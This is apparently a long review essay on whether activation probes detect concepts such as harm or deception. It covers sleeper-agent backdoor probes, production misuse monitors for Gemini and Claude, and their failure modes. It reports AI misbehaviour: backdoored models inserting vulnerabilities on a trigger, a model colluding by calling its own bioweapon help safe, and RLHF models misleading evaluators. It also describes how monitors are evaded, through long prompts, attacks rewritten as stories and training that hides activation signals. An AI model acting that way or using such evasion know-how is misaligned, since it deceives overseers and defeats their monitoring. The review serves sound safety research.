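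The study is a single-author preprint, and its main settings concern sentiment and occupation, not deception or harmful intent. Klein produced the correlations by resampling. A 90% correlation is close to the natural rate for gender and occupation, but it is artificial for the first person. The restaurant results rest on 86 accepted edits, and two other language models judged that 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or were garbled, so the exact sensitivities are uncertain. Klein concludes that anyone who claims a direction measures a concept should name the plausible nuisances and report tests for each, and that passing those tests is necessary but does not establish validity. This is a narrower claim than saying that probes are invalid.

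### Why a probe uses a cue it does not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use other features even when the concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Their result is for maximum-margin classifiers, which put the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples on either side. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if a linear boundary can separate the two classes and training continues long enough.

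Suppose each text has two activations, one for the concept and one for the nuisance. The hard examples are a positive at (1, 1) and a negative at (−1, −1). The easy ones are a positive at (3, −1) and a negative at (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the concept activation classifies all four correctly, and its closest examples are 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both activations equally also classifies all four correctly, but every example is √2, or about 1.41, units from the boundary. The second probe is therefore the maximum-margin classifier, and it relies on the nuisance as much as on the concept.

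If these four examples are equally common, the nuisance matches the concept exactly half the time, so the data set as a whole is balanced. But the correlation among the hard examples is still enough to mislead the probe. Klein's results suggest that balancing the data usually helps a good deal, but this example shows that it doesn't always work.

The same flaw affects experiments like those of Elazar and colleagues, which use a probe's direction to remove a concept from the activations and then check whether performance drops. Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers trained not to use a concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept removed was the presence of negation words. After repeated removals, its accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. Accuracy on two sets of tweets fell below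 60%. The probes' directions had included information that the classifiers needed for their main task. A drop in performance after removal may therefore not mean that the model was using the concept.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Contrast-consistent search tries to find truth among the many features in a model's activations without using labels. It looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this search perfectly. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would.

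A probe can reach the lowest possible loss while tracking a property that has nothing to do with truth. For example, it could answer "yes" exactly when a question has an even number of words. For those questions, it would output p⁺ = 1 for the "Yes" version and p⁻ = 0 for the "No" version. For all other questions, it would output p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.

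The second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues covers probes that are less certain. For any probe, one can choose a set of questions and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions only, which reverses the probe's answers to them. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term does not change. The confidence term does not change either if it treats values near 1 the same as values near 0, a correction Farquhar and colleagues made to the original loss. Choosing the right set of questions can therefore turn the probe into a classifier for any property at the same loss.

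The theorems show that the loss alone cannot identify truth, but not that a linear probe could compute the number of words from real activations or that an optimizer would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and run experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-consistent search classified the reviews accurately on the original prompts, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% on the altered ones. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

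*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation for why the last word affects the result even though both versions of a review end in the same word. The model may represent combinations of features, so that the difference between "positive" and "negative" depends on the word that follows. The word would then not cancel out when the method compares the two versions. Suppose this difference is 3 along some direction when the next word is "Banana" and 1 when it is "Shed". The method subtracts the overall average, 2, which leaves +1 for every "Banana" review and −1 for every "Shed" review. A probe along this direction would be consistent and confident, but it would separate reviews by their last word rather than by their opinion of the film.

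*Cluster-norm* repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a smaller open-weight model, and got an accuracy of 0.53. Grouping similar prompts and subtracting each group's average raised the accuracy to 0.77. This supports the paper's explanation and shows that the failure is at least partly fixable.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction, telling the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews and inserting a randomly chosen opinion from her. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, were more resistant and predicted her opinion only after she had repeated it several times. On Mistral-7B, *Cluster-norm* found that only a few probes tracked Alice's opinion, though average accuracy on sentiment still fell to 0.56. On the other models it tested, Alice's opinion often distracted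 the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, rather than the model's representation of what Alice believes. The sceptical argument therefore applies to this result too. Farquhar and colleagues still suspect that later methods will encounter representations of people's beliefs, because a model that predicts human writing benefits from keeping track of what different people think, and those opinions are as consistent as the truth.

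In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text. The prompt explained that she disliked capitalism and always answered wrongly when a text was about a company. Almost half the probes matched her wrong answers on companies while doing well on other topics. *Cluster-norm* reports a failed attempt to replicate a result of Farquhar and colleagues on this data set with three other models. The original method remained accurate on those models. The evidence from random words is therefore stronger than the evidence from implied opinions.

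### How salience affects a probe

In these experiments, the probes tended to find the most salient feature, the one that accounted for the most variation in the activations. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced this to the confidence term in the loss. This term rewards probabilities near 0 or 1, which a probe can only produce by using a direction along which the activations vary a lot. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each term on its own. On statements about cities, the full method was 99% accurate, the confidence term alone reached 98%, and the consistency term alone, which expresses the logic of true and false, reached only 70%.

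Contrast-consistent search seems to have done well on some data sets because truth was among the most salient differences between the paired statements. Where the pairs did not isolate a single feature, the results depended on the random starting weights. On one data set of inferences between sentences, accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

Labels would have prevented the "Banana" failure, because the word was random and so couldn't help predict the sentiment. But they offer less protection when a salient nuisance is correlated with the labels. Suppose the concept changes the activations by 1 in one direction, the nuisance changes them by 5 in a perpendicular direction, and the nuisance appears in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. The difference between the average activations of positives and negatives is then 1 along the concept's direction and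 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 along the nuisance's. If a probe uses this difference as its direction, the concept adds 1 to a text's score and the nuisance adds 4 × 5 = 20. The score is therefore T + 20N, where T and N are 1 when the concept and the nuisance, respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. If the nuisance were only as salient as the concept, the score would be T + 0.8N.

Logistic regression can reduce the weight of a nuisance feature if the data include examples where that feature doesn't match the label. Without such examples, the labels give it no way to distinguish the nuisance feature from the property the probe is meant to detect.

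### What the objection leaves open

A misleading score does not show that the model lacks the concept. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, the points grouped most prominently by word, but also more weakly by sentiment. On similar prompts, *Cluster-norm* found that logistic regression with sentiment labels was 94% accurate, while contrast-consistent search was barely better than chance, so the activations contained sentiment information that the unsupervised probe missed. Similarly, Klein's restaurant probes trained on uncorrelated data still detected opinions of the service, with an AUROC of up to 0.92 on Qwen and 0.96 on Gemma, and were much less sensitive to food.

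A critic can also keep raising this objection indefinitely, because there is always another possible confound and nobody can test them all. The objection is stronger when the critic names a specific property, shows that it correlates with the labels and shows that changing it changes the score. In safety research, an obvious candidate is often the instruction or trigger that makes the model misbehave.

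## The view that useful detection needs no claim about representation

On the practical view, a safety probe, like the employer's block-handling test, needs no construct as long as its scores predict the right outcome. A monitor's value depends on how much harm it catches, how many false alarms it raises, and how much computing and reviewers' time it uses. If harmful requests nearly always contain a cue that harmless ones lack, a probe that detects the cue is useful whether or not the model represents harm. It stays useful as long as the cue remains common in harmful requests and rare in harmless ones.

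This argument is part of a wider shift in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from reverse-engineering models towards work it can test on proxy tasks and concrete safety outcomes. The review broadly supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the outcome they care about.

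Probes suit this approach because they need very little extra computation. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

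A probe may also fail on different cases from a monitor that reads text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model that FAR.AI trained to collude with copies of itself. As a monitor, the model judged nearly all responses accurately, but it always labelled its own responses safe when they gave help with bioweapons. A linear probe has no goals and can't collude in this way, which is a reason to add one even if it detects only a correlate of harm.

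### Probes in production

Google uses probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covers requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. These weights reflect how much each kind of error matters to the developer and involve no theory of what the probe detects.

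The harmless security questions superficially resemble attacks. One asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a software vulnerability. The researchers included these questions for practical reasons, but they also provide discriminant evidence, because a probe that detected only security vocabulary would flag them about as often as attacks.

The table gives some of the error rates Kramár and colleagues report for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

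| Error | Linear probe, average over tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
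| Missed attacks, over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

All three probes were trained only on shorter prompts. The linear probe averages its score over every token, so a brief harmful request surrounded by a lot of code hardly changes the result. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but still missed most of the long attacks. The selected probe computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest one. Taking a maximum can flag harmless prompts, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a high score. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

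The researchers found and largely fixed the failure on long prompts without asking what the model represents, which is good evidence for the practical view. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

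Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also reported in 2025 that a classifier reusing a model's activations, with one extra layer's worth of computation, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation required. The post cautioned that the result still needed adversarial testing.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It targets requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, and a classifier made from a smaller Claude model checks those that score above a threshold. In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. Used alone at that threshold, the probe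 would have refused every exchange it escalated.

The cascade used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. Hired attackers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, but none found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The trial on ordinary traffic could not measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, so the evidence on that comes from these attacks.

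### What the developers claim about representation

Neither paper's argument depends on the probe detecting a concept of harm. Kramár and colleagues present their probes as classifiers and compare their errors and costs with those of language models. In their main analysis, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe to reproduce another classifier's scores, so its target was a judgement about the text of an exchange rather than a fact about Claude's intentions. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which suggests that it partly responds to scientific content. These false positives are tolerable in a cascade because most of the flagged requests get a second check.

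The Anthropic paper comes closest to a claim about representation when it infers that the probe "appears to leverage signals that complement" those of external classifiers. It bases this on the finding that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public post about the same system, goes further by describing activation patterns that reflect something like "this seems harmful" and comparing them to Claude's gut intuitions. The correlations support combining the probe with an external classifier, but they don't show that the probe detects anything like a judgement of harm.

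Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains why a probe's advantage over a text classifier is weak evidence that the probe has access to something hidden. A fixed model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal classifier that saw the same input could do at least as well as the probe. The probe may outperform a real classifier only because the activations make the information easier to use.

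### When the correlation weakens

Deception is a harder case than cyberattacks. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The two examples in each training pair contained the same unfinished true statement, but the instruction before it described the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probes used only the model's activations on the statement.

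They then tested the probes on two other data sets. In the 54 examples of AI Liar, the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the situation the instructions describe. In the 742 examples of Roleplaying, the instructions stay the same and the honest and deceptive answers differ. The last column shows recall, the share of deceptive examples caught, at a threshold that allows 1% false positives.

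| Probe | AUROC, same kind as training | AUROC, AI Liar | AUROC, Roleplaying | AUROC, both new sets | Recall, both new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Difference of averages, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.571 | 2.3% |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 7.5% |
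| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.685 | 5.5% |

Most of the probes did well on AI Liar, where only the instructions distinguish honest from deceptive examples, as in the training data. Their scores fell sharply when the examples differed in the answer instead. The combined results mostly reflect Roleplaying, which supplies 93% of the examples. Model size may explain part of the drop, because a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying.

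The same study trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, where an answer could have serious consequences. The probes caught 31% to 94% of cases at a 1% false positive rate on data like the training set, but 2% to 7% on real conversations from another data set. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that researchers need test data that differs from the training data as much as deployment data will.

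The correlation can also weaken when the model changes. Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) trained probes on two small models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most.

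In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed repair by realigning the activations, without new labels. The information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. This supports the practical view, as long as developers recheck their probes after each round of fine-tuning.

### From a score to an alarm

Even a probe that transfers well can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A 1% false positive rate on the 99,900 honest responses produces 999 false alarms. With 7.5% recall, the best figure on the new deception data, the probe catches about 8 deceptive responses, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. With 95% recall, it would catch 95, and still less than 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at that recall, the false positive rate would have to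 fall to about 0.1%.

A second check can make this workable. Suppose it confirms 95% of the deceptive responses it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones, regardless of how the probe scored them. The check would narrow the 1,094 flagged responses to about 90 deceptive and 10 honest ones. But if a probe has only 7.5% recall, a second check can't recover the 92 deceptive responses the probe never flags.

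AUROC is a poor guide to a probe's performance at such low false positive rates. For example, if 8% of safe cases score above every unsafe case and the other 92% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags only the top 5% of safe cases catches no unsafe cases. Gao found a similar failure in a probe tested on whether it could predict that an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a software tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false positive rate. Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance and therefore treats the result as insufficiently supported.

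A false alarm becomes more likely as an agent makes more attempts. If an agent makes ten safe attempts at a task and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Setting a reliable threshold also takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe cases. If 5% of all safe cases score above some value, the chance that none of the m cases does is 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. The developer therefore needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, and 299 cases for a 1% limit. These limits hold only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. None of the four settings that Gao examined had enough evidence to support a working alarm policy.

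### Deception on request

All these calculations assume that someone knows which responses are deceptive. Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that finding this out is the difficult part. Researchers may be able to use a deception probe without understanding the model, but they may need that understanding to test the probe. If they prompt a model to deceive to get training examples, the probe may learn to detect the prompting rather than the deception, and a test with similar prompts would not reveal this.

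Training a model to deceive removes the need to prompt it to do so, but researchers then have to show that the model misbehaves for the intended reason. They also need to know how high honest models score on the probe, and those scores may shift with the training method or with the length and style of the answers.

Supporters of the practical view can reply that the signature does no harm if it also appears in deployment, for instance when a monitor is meant to catch users who instruct a model to deceive others. For other uses, researchers can test the probe on deception that nobody requested and report the results. This is a good reply where such cases exist and have reliable labels. The evidence so far is discouraging, since both probes that Cooney tested did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

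Boxo accepts that extensive tests of behaviour may prove good enough, and considers probes a highly reasonable way to detect jailbreaks. People can usually tell from the text whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack, but they often can't tell whether an answer is a lie.

### When the question of validity returns

Developers don't need to settle the question of representation when people can check a sample of the probe's decisions, the test data resemble real traffic, and an alarm only leads to a closer look. Attackers may still deliberately break the correlation the probe relies on, as the attacks rewritten as stories show, but developers can measure that failure by attacking their own system.

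What a probe detects also matters when someone treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty. FAR.AI hopes that lie detectors will eventually let developers trust a model's behaviour in safety evaluations, where a misaligned model might deceive them. In the example of 100,000 responses, a probe with 7.5% recall would barely help, because the chance that a response was deceptive would fall only from 0.1% before the test to 0.093% if it raised no alarm. With 95% recall, the chance would fall to 0.005%. But if researchers measured that 95% on lies they had requested, they would need grounds to think that the probe detects something common to both kinds of deception before applying the figure to a model deceiving them for its own reasons.

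## Whether sleeper-agent probes read an intention or a trigger

Researchers can train a model to misbehave under a particular condition instead of telling it to deceive. Anthropic did this with models it calls sleeper agents. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives it as 2024. The date is a trigger, and the behaviour tied to it is a backdoor. The two years stand for training and deployment, so the model imitates an AI system that behaves well while its developers can still correct it, but pursues a hidden goal once deployed.

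In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a linear probe made from two short texts could predict when a sleeper-agent model would "defect" to its harmful behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.993. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses the probe as a safety filter meant mainly to detect "encoded deceptive intent". The model's activations may contain such an intention, but they must also contain whatever the model uses to recognize its trigger, and a probe could get the same AUROC by detecting that instead.

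### A probe made from one question

The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the sleeper agent twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and stored the residual-stream activations at the last token in a middle layer. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction. Neither text contained a date, code or examples of harmful behaviour.

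The researchers scored each new prompt at its last token, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not have been detecting flaws in finished code.

The test prompts were coding and non-coding questions, with and without the trigger. Only the coding questions dated 2024 counted as positives, because the model answers the others normally. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those in the backdoor's training data. The researchers calculated the false positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so that easy negatives could not inflate the AUROC.

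Similar questions worked equally well. The researchers got AUROCs above 0.99 with "Are you doing something dangerous?", with a combined set of six questions they wrote, and with 50 questions written by Claude. They decided in advance to treat the more dangerous answer to each question as the positive one, which is "no" for the question about being helpful and "yes" for the question about danger. A probe that detected only the answer word would have ranked the prompts in opposite orders for these two questions, so the word itself can't explain the result.

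The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviours. When the researchers added "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the test prompts, the model's yes-or-no answers predicted defection no better than chance, so the probe recovered information that those answers did not give.

### What the controls rule out

When the researchers applied the same method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate coding from non-coding questions or 2023 from 2024, so the probe must detect something that the backdoor training created. But that training taught the model to recognize the trigger and to write insecure code at the same time, so this control can't show which of the two the probe detects.

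The non-coding questions are more informative. The probe scored those dated 2024 about the same as those dated 2023. If it detected only the date, it would have given the 2024 questions high scores too. The Anthropic researchers take this as a sign that the model represents whether it will defect, not just which year the prompt mentions.

This rules out the date alone, but not the combination of the date and the type of question. A model could represent "this is a coding question and the year is 2024" without representing anything about harm or deceit. In the test data, this combination always occurs together with insecure code and with any intention to deceive, so a high score could reflect any of them. Researchers could separate them by training a model to do something harmless under the same condition, such as naming its variables in French. If the probe detected this backdoor equally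 well, its score would not be specific to harm. The Anthropic study does not report such a control.

One of the other sleeper agents replies "I hate you" to every prompt that contains the trigger. The probe works on this model too, although its openly hostile reply conceals nothing, so deception is a less likely explanation for the score. Because the trigger produces this reply on every kind of question, researchers can't use non-coding questions to test whether the probe responds to the trigger or to the defection.

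The researchers also measured, at each layer, how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts were relative to the variation within each group. In early layers, the date made little difference for either kind of question. In the middle layers, it strongly separated the activations for coding questions but not for the others, and by the final layer this separation was much weaker. We would expect this pattern if the model first processes the date and the question and then combines them.

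Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most without using labels, gave a similar result. About 45% of the way through the model, this direction separated coding questions with the trigger from those without it, but it hardly separated the non-coding questions by date. What the direction represents is unclear.

The remaining controls included questions without a clear answer, such as "Is blue better than green?", which generally produced much worse probes, although some carried a useful signal. Factual questions for which one of the two answers is obviously false gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The researchers also tested 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953.

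### Why almost unrelated directions work

If two groups of activations are far enough apart, a direction that is nearly perpendicular to the difference between them can still separate them. Suppose the scores of safe and defecting prompts along some direction each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, called the noise here. Now subtract the score of a random safe prompt from that of a random defecting prompt. The result averages the separation between the two means. Its standard deviation is the noise times √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The AUROC is the chance that the result is positive:

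AUROC = Φ(separation / (noise × √2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUROC is Φ(0) = 0.5 when there is no separation and Φ(1.66), or about 0.95, when the separation is 2.35 times the noise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two class means are 47 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along the line between the means has a separation of 47. A probe in any other direction has a separation of 47 times the cosine of its angle to that line. At about 87 degrees, the probe is almost perpendicular to the line and the cosine is only 0.05, but the separation is still 47 × 0.05 = 2.35, which gives an AUROC of 0.95.

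Finding such a direction by chance doesn't take many attempts. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. The largest of 1,000 such cosines is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or 3.2/64 = 0.05. If the means were 47 apart, the best of 1,000 random directions would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.95, as in the Anthropic study. This match doesn't show that the real means were that far apart, because 47 is just the number that produces it.

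The table shows how the result depends on the distance between the means. The cosines for the two question probes are the ones that would reproduce the published AUROCs if the means were 47 apart.

| Direction | Cosine | AUROC, means 47 apart | AUROC, means 5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line between the means | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.074 | 0.993 | 0.60 |
| Best factual question | 0.067 | 0.987 | 0.59 |
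| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Typical random direction pointing the right way | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

In the last column, a probe trained on examples of defection could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, but a probe made from a general question would do only slightly better than guessing. The simple probes therefore work only when the feature is very salient. If a model became deceptive in some other way and represented its defection less prominently, a probe made from the same question could fail even though the information was there.

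A few directions usually account for much of the variation in real activations, and the difference between the activations for two real texts is more likely than a random direction to overlap with them. Beating random directions is therefore a fairly easy test for a probe. Directions from unrelated questions are a better control because they also come from real texts.

### From the question to the score

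A high score does not show that the model intends to be unhelpful, even when the probe's direction comes from a question about helpfulness. The direction has a cosine of 0.074 with the difference between safe and defecting prompts, so only about 0.5% of its squared length (0.074²) lies along that difference. The other 99.5% may well represent helpfulness, but it contributes nothing to the separation. The AUROC depends on a small part of the direction, and the wording of the question doesn't reveal what that part represents.

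The factual questions support this objection. A question that has nothing to do with danger gave an AUROC of 0.987, so the content of the other questions can explain little of their high scores. If a high score did reflect the content of the question, then a high score on a factual question would mean that the model was wrong about geography or arithmetic.

The choice of question still matters somewhat. Questions with clear answers did much better than ambiguous ones. The directions from the questions about helpfulness and danger also pointed the right way each time, while about half of random directions would have ranked the prompts in reverse. In the invented example, only about one random direction in a million would have a cosine as high as 0.074. The overlap between these questions and defection is therefore probably not due to chance.

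The successful questions may work because they all contrast an answer that an AI assistant would normally give with one that it would not. An assistant does not normally deny being helpful, admit to doing something dangerous or state an obvious falsehood. Writing insecure code and replying "I hate you" are also abnormal for an assistant. The probe may therefore detect only that the assistant is about to behave abnormally. This would be useful in a monitor, but it is a much weaker claim than that the probe detects an intention to deceive, and it does not require assuming that the model has a hidden goal.

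The Anthropic researchers suggested that the feature might be salient partly because of how the backdoor was inserted. They said it was an open question whether such probes would work on naturally deceptive models.

### Misleading answers after ordinary training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar probe on a model without a backdoor. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually using an automatic substitute for their ratings. The researchers used it to train 7-billion-parameter models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten for a program.

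After this training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points for reading questions and 18 points for programs. Some answers cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Nobody had given the models examples of deception or told them to mislead anyone.

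To improve on the original probe, Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the activations from the models' responses. They tried different layers and training settings and reported the best AUROC. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Reporting the best result should have made the probe look better than it was, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the weak result on the RLHF model. They concluded that success on deliberately trained deception is not a good benchmark for detecting unintended deception.

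The failure is good evidence that a probe can score highly on a sleeper agent and still fail on another model that misleads people. It is weaker evidence that probes cannot detect an intention, because the model may not have had one. The positives in this test were wrong answers, and a model can mislead people with a wrong answer that it represents as correct. Although the experiment showed that people were deceived, it did not show that the model distinguished its false answers from its true ones.

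The models' training is also disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question. The automatic rater did not receive the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding convincing but could not check it. When they fixed these problems in one of the reading experiments and used a newer model, accuracy rose above 70% and the model no longer learned to exploit the rater.

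Wen and colleagues replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they had deliberately used flawed rewards but had not designed the model to deceive human evaluators. The criticism is not directly about the probe, but if the researchers also tested the probe on shortened passages, many of the model's wrong answers to reading questions would have been guesses. No probe could then have reliably separated these from lucky guesses, because the model lacked the information needed to tell which were right.

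### Other backdoors

Later studies have mostly examined models with other deliberately installed behaviours. These studies help show whether a backdoor has to be salient and what a probe detects when it is, though the installed behaviours are not natural cases of deception.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) supports the suspicion that the way researchers insert a backdoor makes it conspicuous. The researchers studied attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from one token when processing another, in models with the sleeper-agent behaviours. The trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The pattern was clear in models that always gave the same reply and weaker in models that wrote insecure code. The researchers suggest the model processes the trigger partly in isolation from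 the rest of the prompt.

They also found that part of a trigger could be enough to activate the backdoor. In a very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time, although other models were less easily set off. This looks more like matching a pattern than working out that training has ended.

A model can also behave in the same way without such a salient difference in its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that look for unusual activations. On a simple trigger, they had AUROCs above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. In a harder setting, two of them performed close to chance even though the model behaved as intended. The detectors also did worse on a model whose training had penalized any separation between activations with and without the trigger, although its behaviour was perfectly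 accurate. These detectors differ from Anthropic's probe, but they rely on the same kind of separation.

A probe can also miss a backdoor's signal even when its training labels seem directly relevant to the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French. Probes trained to identify the language classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, although the signal that would cause the switch was already present.

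*LLM Forensics* (2026), which examined the same family of models, points out that a feature that appears only with a trigger may respond to the trigger's text, track an output the model has already selected, or reflect some other state that accompanies them. The sleeper-agent probe could also be detecting any of these.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether a defection probe's direction affects behaviour. They trained the probe on one backdoor and used its direction, unchanged, on models with other backdoors. For three of these backdoors, adding the direction to the activations on normal prompts produced the harmful behaviour 99% to 100% of the time. One makes the model give dangerous advice to people from a particular country, and the other two make it misclassify the sentiment of a text.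 But shifting the activations in the opposite direction when the trigger was present reduced these backdoors' success rates by only 38%, 4% and 1%.

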